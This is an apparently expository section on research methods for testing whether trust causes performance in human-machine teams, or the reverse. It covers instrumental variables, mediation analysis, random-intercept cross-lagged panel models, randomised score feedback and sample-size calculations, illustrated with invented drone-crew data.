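If a treatment changes trust and has no other way of affecting performance, researchers can estimate the effect of trust itself. Suppose they choose half of 100 drone crews at random to hear a previous crew's encouraging remarks about the pilot. All 100 crews then fly with the same pilot. These results are invented:

| | No encouragement | Encouragement | Difference |
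|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust before the mission, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Average score | 200 | 212 | 12 |

The encouragement raised trust by 0.8 points and the score by 12. If all of the gain came through trust, each point of trust was worth:

12 / 0.8 = 15 points of score

Statisticians call the encouragement an instrumental variable. Skilled crews may both trust the pilot more and score higher, so simply comparing trusting crews with distrustful ones could be misleading. Because skilled crews are no more likely than others to hear the encouragement, their skill doesn't bias this estimate.

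The estimate is valid only if the encouragement affects the score solely through trust. Suppose the earlier crew also mentioned that repeating a message helps when the pilot doesn't respond, and that this tip alone raised the score by 8 points. Trust then accounts for only 4 of the 12 points, and its true effect is 4 / 0.8, or 5 points of score per point of trust. If the tip accounted for all 12, trust had no effect. The table would look the same in each case, so the researchers would have to judge from what they told the crews whether the encouragement could plausibly have affected the score in another way.

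This problem is much worse when a treatment barely changes trust. The encouragement raised trust by 0.8, so each point it adds to the score by a route other than trust adds 1.25 to the estimate. If it had raised trust by only 0.1, the same point would add 10. Human-like cues would therefore make a poor instrument, even if a large study eventually found that they change trust a little.

Chance also affects the estimate. If the 12-point gain had a standard error of 5, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 22 points. The interval for the effect of one point of trust would then run from about 3 to 27 points, before allowing for any uncertainty about the rise in trust.

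The figure of 15 is also an average, so it can hide harm. Suppose half the crews started with too little trust and gained 30 points from the encouragement, while the other half already trusted the pilot too much and lost 6. The average gain is still 12, but a manager who encouraged every crew because trust adds 15 points on average would make the second half perform worse. Some treatments also raise trust in some crews and lower it in others. A warning about faults might reassure a sceptical navigator that the researchers know about them, but worry one who had expected a perfect pilot. When this happens, the estimate doesn't describe an average effect for any clear group of crews.

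Researchers can't prove that a treatment affects performance only through trust, but they can look for signs that it has other effects. They can compare several unrelated treatments. If encouraging remarks, an apology and a teammate label all imply a gain of about 15 performance points per point of trust, a separate side effect is less likely to explain each result. They can also give the encouragement before a task that people do without the machine. If scores still rise, the encouragement must do something besides change people's trust in the machine.

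Researchers could also vary the machine's capability separately by giving some crews a good pilot and others a poor one, then encouraging half the crews in each group at random. Comparing crews that have the same pilot keeps capability fixed. If trust works by increasing reliance, the encouragement should help crews with the good pilot and could hurt those with the poor one. A study that pooled the two groups might find no effect.

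### Why mediation analysis does not escape the problem

Many researchers instead use mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect into a part that passes through trust and a part that doesn't. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Estimate how much the treatment changes trust.
2. Estimate how much the score rises with trust among crews that had the same treatment.
3. Multiply the two figures to get the effect through trust.

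Random assignment protects only the first step. The second step relies on differences in trust between crews that were not randomly assigned, so skill or any other common cause can distort its result.

Suppose the encouragement raises trust by 0.8 and the score by 12, but the whole gain in score comes from the tip about repeating messages, and trust has no effect on it. Within each group, skilled crews both trust the pilot more and score higher, so the score rises by 10 for every extra point of trust. Mediation analysis would then attribute 0.8 × 10, or 8 of the 12 points, to trust, when the correct number is zero. Testing more crews would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

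*When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* calls team trust "a crucial mediating factor", but people rated their trust only after finishing the work. If good work raised trust, a mediation analysis would show that as trust improving the work.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* has a related weakness. After finding that the human-like cues did not directly change trust, the researchers used how human each participant found the AI as the main predictor in their model. That measure depends partly on the cues but also on the participant. Someone who likes technology might find an AI both more human and more trustworthy, whichever version she saw.

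In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) randomly showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant with one or three functions, with or without a short rationale. Showing three functions made the assistant seem more versatile, but no other main effect survived correction for multiple tests. People who saw the assistant as more versatile also tended to find it more intelligent, and those who found it more intelligent trusted it more. However, showing more functions did not reliably increase perceived intelligence or trust, so these correlations may not reflect a chain of causes.

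A negative result from mediation analysis isn't conclusive either. *Personalized to Persuade* found no evidence that trust mediated the effects of an AI's warmth or its use of personal context on reliance. But a common cause can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. If less skilled crews trusted the pilot more because they needed it, their low scores could hide a real benefit of trust.

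Researchers can at least calculate how strong a common cause would have to be to produce their result. In the tip example, skill would explain the whole supposed effect if the difference in skill that accompanies each extra point of trust raised the score by 10 points. If a plausible difference in skill could do that, the analysis gives little reason to believe that trust helped.

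## Following teams over time and controlling what they learn of their score

If researchers measure trust and performance after every mission, they can test whether a crew's trust predicts its next score and whether its score predicts its later trust. Randomly varying what crews learn about their scores is a stronger test of whether performance changes trust.

### The cross-lagged model

Researchers often analyse repeated measurements with a cross-lagged panel model, which has one equation for each direction:

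trust at t + 1 = a × trust at t + b × performance at t + error

performance at t + 1 = c × performance at t + d × trust at t + error

Here t is one mission and t + 1 is the next, and both variables are in standard deviations above or below the average crew. King's College London's *x for cross lag* (2023) explains that the model takes account of the variables' starting levels, their stability and their earlier association. The cross-lagged coefficients, b and d, therefore show whether one variable predicts change in the other. With invented values, the coefficients mean the following:

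| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | A crew keeps 60% of its lead or deficit in trust |
| b | 0.2 | Of two crews with equal trust, one that scores 1 standard deviation higher will have 0.2 more trust next time |
| c | 0.5 | A crew keeps half of its lead or deficit in score |
| d | 0.1 | Of two crews with equal scores, one with 1 standard deviation more trust will score 0.1 higher next time |

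For a crew 1 standard deviation above average in trust but 1 below in performance, the model predicts trust of 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.4 after the next mission, and performance of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.4. The crew's poor score lowers its predicted trust by 0.2, and its high trust raises its predicted performance by 0.1.

The values of b and d depend partly on how well each variable is measured, so they don't establish that performance affects trust twice as strongly as trust affects performance. If a short questionnaire measures trust poorly, the model can't fully adjust for earlier trust, and a good score may seem to raise trust when the crew's trust was already high.

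### Why stable differences mislead the simple model

Some crews are more trusting than others on every mission, and some are more skilful. Suppose a crew's trust ratings on any two missions correlate at 0.60, and so do its scores. Trust and score correlate at 0.30, whether they come from the same mission or different ones. All of this comes from lasting differences between crews, and nothing that happens on one mission affects the next. The true values of b and d are therefore zero, but the model gives:

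b = (0.30 − 0.60 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.13

By symmetry, d is also 0.13. The model is misleading because one mission's rating imperfectly measures a crew's usual trust. The score is related to that usual trust, so it helps predict the next rating without having caused it. With about 310 crews, a researcher would have an 80% chance of finding b significant, and a larger study would be even more likely to produce this false result.

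Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that this problem can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about whether an effect exists, which variable affects the other more, and whether an effect is positive or negative. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested the model on randomly selected pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study and found that it almost always indicated a causal effect.

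Hamaker and colleagues address this by giving each team its own stable average for each variable, called a random intercept. The two equations then apply only to deviations from those averages. For example, suppose crew A usually rates its trust at 4.2 and scores 230, while crew B usually rates its trust at 3.0 and scores 190. On the next mission, A scores 210 and B scores 205. In the simple model, A counts as the better performer. In the random-intercept model, A is 20 points below its usual score and B is 15 above, and researchers can test whether A's trust then falls below 4.2 and B's rises above 3.0.

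According to *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models*, this adjusts for every stable difference whose influence stays constant, even if nobody measured it. The correction can be large. In *Dynamic development of psychological resources among parents and primary caregivers*, a study of resilience and personal growth, adding random intercepts to the simple model reduced the cross-lagged coefficients from 0.14–0.18 to 0.07–0.11, and two of the four were no longer significant.

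The random-intercept model needs at least three waves of measurement. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* also cites evidence that the model can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four waves. The 22 drone crews rated their trust only twice, so this model can't separate lasting differences in trust between crews from changes within each crew.

Researchers disagree about how often to use the random-intercept model. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, recommends models that separate out stable traits, while *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* objects to using them everywhere. Separating out stable traits can also hide real effects. If an early success permanently raised a crew's trust, the model might count the increase as part of the crew's stable average.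 For human-machine teams, though, the random-intercept model seems the better starting point, because people differ in their attitudes toward machines and in the skills they bring to every mission.

### Why earlier does not mean cause

Even with random intercepts, a change in trust can come before a change in performance without causing it. Suppose that near the end of the second mission, a navigator works out how to phrase messages so that the pilot understands them. The pilot starts responding properly, so the navigator reports more trust, and the crew scores higher on the third mission. The navigator's new skill caused both changes.

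Her skill is a common cause that changes over time, and random intercepts remove only common causes that stay the same. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* concludes that the random-intercept model can therefore produce spurious findings, much as the simple model does. Researchers can measure and adjust for changing causes such as skill, workload and mission difficulty, but they may miss one. *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* (2022) distinguishes models that rely on researchers measuring every common cause from models that use mathematical assumptions to account for unmeasured stable ones.

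The time between measurements also matters. Suppose performance on one mission affects trust after the next with a coefficient of 0.20, half of any difference in either variable carries over from one mission to the next, and trust doesn't affect performance. The drone crews' two questionnaires were six missions apart, and over that gap the coefficient would be only about 0.04. A researcher could easily conclude that performance doesn't affect trust when the second measurement simply came too late.

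### What studies over time have found

Studies of human-machine teams have measured trust repeatedly, but often with too few teams or waves for these models. The spacecraft experiment by Qin and colleagues had just enough waves, with three sessions. People at first rated the supposed AI's helpfulness and leadership below those of a human in the same role, but the difference was negligible by the third session. With only 12 human-machine teams, however, a cross-lagged analysis could not reliably show whether better ratings led to better flying.

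Research on human-only teams has larger samples. *Trust Development and Performance in Self-Managed Teams* (Miles, 2016) followed 96 student teams of five for most of a 15-week course. Each team wrote recommendations for four business cases, and members rated their trust in the team on a five-point scale before the first case and after every case. Four raters who didn't know the hypotheses scored the work on a seven-point scale.

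| Case | Effect of a point of trust on the case score | Weeks from trust to case | Effect of a point of case score on later trust | Weeks from case to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.63 | 1 | −0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.53 | 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.17 | 2 | −0.05 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.28 | 3 | 0.04 | 1 |

The estimates adjust for the previous case score or trust rating where there was one, and the −0.53 estimate also adjusts for exam results and attendance. No estimate of the effect of performance on trust was significant. In the text, Miles treats only the −0.53 estimate as a significant effect of trust on the next score, although one table also marks a similar estimate for the first case as significant.

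A one-point difference in average trust is unrealistically large for these teams, because most of the variation in trust was between members of the same team. Team averages probably differed by about 0.3 points, so the estimate of −0.53 implies that more trusting teams scored about 0.16 points lower on the second case. That estimate is also one significant result among several tests. But all four estimates are negative, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust generally improves a team's work.

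The task may explain part of this. Members could divide a case and combine the pieces, so members of trusting teams may have checked each other's work less. Higher trust did predict better teamwork ratings, with coefficients from 0.14 to 0.32, but members supplied both the trust and the teamwork ratings. Someone relying only on questionnaires would have concluded that trust helped.

A simpler explanation for why performance showed no effect on trust is that the raters scored the cases after the course had ended, so the teams had not seen their scores when they rated their trust. Their trust did respond to how evenly members shared the work, and was 0.04 to 0.05 points lower for each extra percentage point of spread in members' contributions.

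Trust seems to change more when teams learn how well they did. In *The space between*, Jaakson, Reino and McClenaghan (2018) surveyed 71 international student teams that worked together online. Average trust hardly changed over the projects, but it fell significantly in teams that received negative feedback. Trust also explained a small part of the link between earlier and later performance. In *Comparing the Development of Intragroup Trust and Performance Feedback Influence*, Thompson (2011) repeatedly gave four-person teams feedback during a three-hour management simulation. Feedback from the first cycle helped predict how trust developed. In both studies the feedback depended on the teams' work, so teams that received negative feedback may already have noticed that they were doing badly.

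Shorter intervals make it easier to follow a team's reactions, but the order of measurement still matters. In *Assessing Trust and Effectiveness in Virtual Teams*, Coovert, Miller and Bennett (2017) had 99 three-person teams complete three 40-minute search-and-rescue missions in a simulator. They measured trust before the first mission and after each mission, separating confidence in teammates' competence from emotional ties to them.

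An early increase in emotional trust predicted early performance, but later increases did not. Changes in competence-based trust did not predict performance, but an improvement in performance between the first two missions predicted higher competence-based trust. So whether trust predicted performance or performance predicted trust seemed to depend on the type of trust.

Two problems weaken these results. The early increase in trust is the change from before the first mission to just after it. If "performance at time one" means the first mission, as the labels suggest, then part of the increase may have come after the performance it supposedly affected. The fit statistics also imply that the analysis treated 297 people as independent, although the three members of each team shared one score.

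*Measuring team trust*, a meta-analysis of 118 studies, found a weaker link between trust and performance when studies measured the two at different times or from different sources. The average correlation of 0.30 in human-only teams may therefore overstate how well trust predicts later performance. Evidence for effects in both directions is stronger for team cohesion. *Modeling reciprocal team cohesion-performance relationships* (2015) combined 17 cross-lagged studies and found that cohesion and performance each predicted the other. But cohesion is not the same as trust, and stable differences between teams could inflate both estimates.

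### Randomly controlling what crews know

To test whether performance changes trust, researchers can randomly choose which crews see their scores. The simplest version changes only the order of two screens. Half the crews see their score and then rate their trust, and the other half rate their trust first. Both groups have flown the same kind of mission with the same pilot, and all crews eventually see their score.

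Researchers should test whether trust correlates more strongly with the score among crews that have seen it, rather than compare average trust between the groups. A high score should raise trust and a low score should lower it, so the average might not change even if every crew responded strongly. If the correlation were 0.5 with the score visible and 0.2 without it, researchers would need about 134 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

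Changing the comparison is more efficient. The drone crews saw their scores beside the averages of earlier crews. A researcher could tell a crew that scored 200 either that a group of strong crews averaged 240, which would make 200 look bad, or that a group of weaker crews averaged 160, which would make it look good. Both statements would be true. If the difference in trust were half a standard deviation, 64 crews in each group would be enough to detect it. Staw tested the same path with false feedback, but showing a real comparison group avoids giving crews a false score.

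In either version, participants should rate their trust before the next mission. If they rated it afterwards, crews that got bad news might have tried harder or given up, and the new results would also have affected their trust. Because feedback could change effort in this way, an effect of feedback on the next score would not show that trust caused the change.

Even with the score hidden, crews know something about their performance, since a photographer can tell when he has missed a target. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the extra information in the score, which may be small if crews already judge their performance well.

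### How many teams a study needs

A correlation between trust and performance needs one pair of figures per team, so the number of teams determines how small a correlation a study can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is:

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

| True correlation | Teams needed |
|---|---|
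| 0.10 | 783 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.57 | 22 |

A study of 22 drone crews can therefore reliably detect only correlations of about 0.57 or more, nearly twice the average correlation in human-only teams. Counting all 44 people as separate cases would put this threshold too low, at 0.41, because crewmates share one score and one pilot, and the second person adds much less information than another crew would.

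Adding missions doesn't solve this problem either, because six scores from each of 85 crews are not equivalent to one score from each of 510 crews. Repeated scores do reduce noise and allow comparisons within a crew, which is how the random-intercept model uses them.

Cross-lagged effects are often smaller than ordinary correlations, so detecting them can require far more teams. With the stability and correlation in the earlier example, detecting a coefficient of 0.10 from two waves would take about 540 crews. More waves would reduce that number if the effect stayed constant. Mulder, whose *Frequently Asked Questions* covers these models, wrote powRICLPM, a program that calculates sample sizes for the random-intercept version.

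### One experiment for both directions

A single experiment could test both directions and include a machine that people shouldn't rely on. In each drone mission, the agent would recommend camera positions for 20 targets, and the crew could accept each recommendation or choose a position itself. The researchers would randomly assign crews to every combination of three conditions:

- The crew hears encouraging or neutral remarks about the agent from earlier crews.
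- The agent is right 85% or 55% of the time, while crews working alone are right about 70% of the time.
- The crew sees its score after each mission or doesn't.

That makes eight combinations. The remarks have to be true and contain no tips about the task, since the encouragement must affect the score only through trust. Each crew would then go through the following steps:

1. The crew completes one mission without the agent, so the researchers know its own ability.
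2. It hears the remarks, and each member rates their trust before using the agent.
3. For each target, the crew records its own choice, sees the agent's recommendation and makes a final decision. The researchers can then separate reliance from agreement.
4. After the mission, the crew sees either its score or a neutral screen. Each person rates their trust in the agent and in the other person separately.
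5. The crew repeats steps 3 and 4 for five more missions.

Crews whose scores are hidden would not learn the correct positions until the end. Separate trust ratings for each member matter because an error can lower trust in one member without detectably affecting trust in another, as Kim and colleagues found.

If encouragement raised crews' reliance from 50% to 70% of recommendations, and they didn't distinguish good advice from bad, their accuracy with the better agent would rise from 77.5% to 80.5%. With the weaker agent, it would fall from 62.5% to 59.5%. Averaged over both agents, the effects would cancel out.

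The hypotheses predict different patterns:

| Hypothesis | Encouragement with the better agent | Encouragement with the weaker agent | Effect of seeing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust improves performance whatever the agent's capability | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | None predicted |
| Trust affects performance through reliance | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls | None predicted |
| Performance changes trust, but not the reverse | No change | No change | Trust follows the score more closely |
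| Trust affects reliance, and performance changes trust | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls | Trust follows the score more closely |
| Capability is only a common cause | No change | No change | None; trust is higher with the better agent either way |

The crews that hear encouraging remarks about the weaker agent are the best test of whether high trust always goes with high performance. If they trust the agent highly and do worst, that claim is false for this task. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* reports a similar pattern in a computer simulation, where the scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust (73.2) but the lowest success rate (33.4%). That result follows from the simulation's rules, so only an experiment can show whether people behave this way.

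If three points of accuracy equal half a standard deviation, the experiment would need about 128 crews, 16 in each combination, to detect an effect of encouragement that reverses between the agents. If encouragement helped with the better agent but made no difference with the weaker one, detecting the difference would take about 500 crews. If scores on the solo mission correlated at 0.6 with later ones, using them to adjust for ability would give 82 crews about as much precision as 128 without the adjustment.

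Timing could also hide an effect, because the remarks will matter less as crews gain experience. In Guo and Yang's two-count model, a navigator might start with α = 4 and β = 1, a trust of 0.80, instead of α = 3 and β = 2, a trust of 0.60. After the same eight successes and two failures as before, her trust would be 0.71 instead of 0.65, so the gap would have shrunk from 0.20 to 0.06. The main comparison should therefore use the first few missions, which the researchers should choose in advance.

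The six rounds would also help check the cross-lagged models. If random encouragement raised trust but not accuracy, and a model still found a strong effect of trust on performance, that would be good reason to doubt similar models in studies without random assignment.

### Using real agents

A hidden experimenter gives researchers close control over the pilot but limits the size of a study. At seven hours per crew, 128 crews would take an experimenter almost 900 hours. The experimenter may also tire, improve with practice or unconsciously help some crews more than others.

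Real agents can already replace the experimenter in many tasks. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied trust and team performance with agents built on language models, and the quiz tournaments also used real agents. In the drone experiment, a real agent could read ordinary messages, so people would not have to use a fixed list of phrases.

The agent's capability is hard to control. Researchers could use a smaller model as the weaker agent, but it might also write worse explanations or respond at a different speed, and either could affect trust. It would be better to use one agent for everyone and replace some of its correct recommendations, chosen at random in advance, with wrong ones. Its explanations would have to match the wrong answers, or crews would notice the substitution. A hidden experimenter is still useful for rare, carefully timed faults, such as the cyberattack the drone crews faced.

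Companies also update and withdraw their models, so an agent may change during a study. An agent could start out less capable than the humans and end up more capable. Relying on it would then go from hurting the team's performance to helping it, much as newer tools reversed the slowdown in METR's first trial.

The safest solution is to keep a copy of a downloadable model with fixed settings. If researchers have to use a company's online service, they can record the version and test the agent on the same problems before every session. They should also assign crews to all eight combinations within each week, so that an update affects every group. That keeps the comparison fair, but the result may be an average over two different agents. If the update raises the agent from below the humans' ability to above it, the researchers should analyse the periods before and after the update separately.
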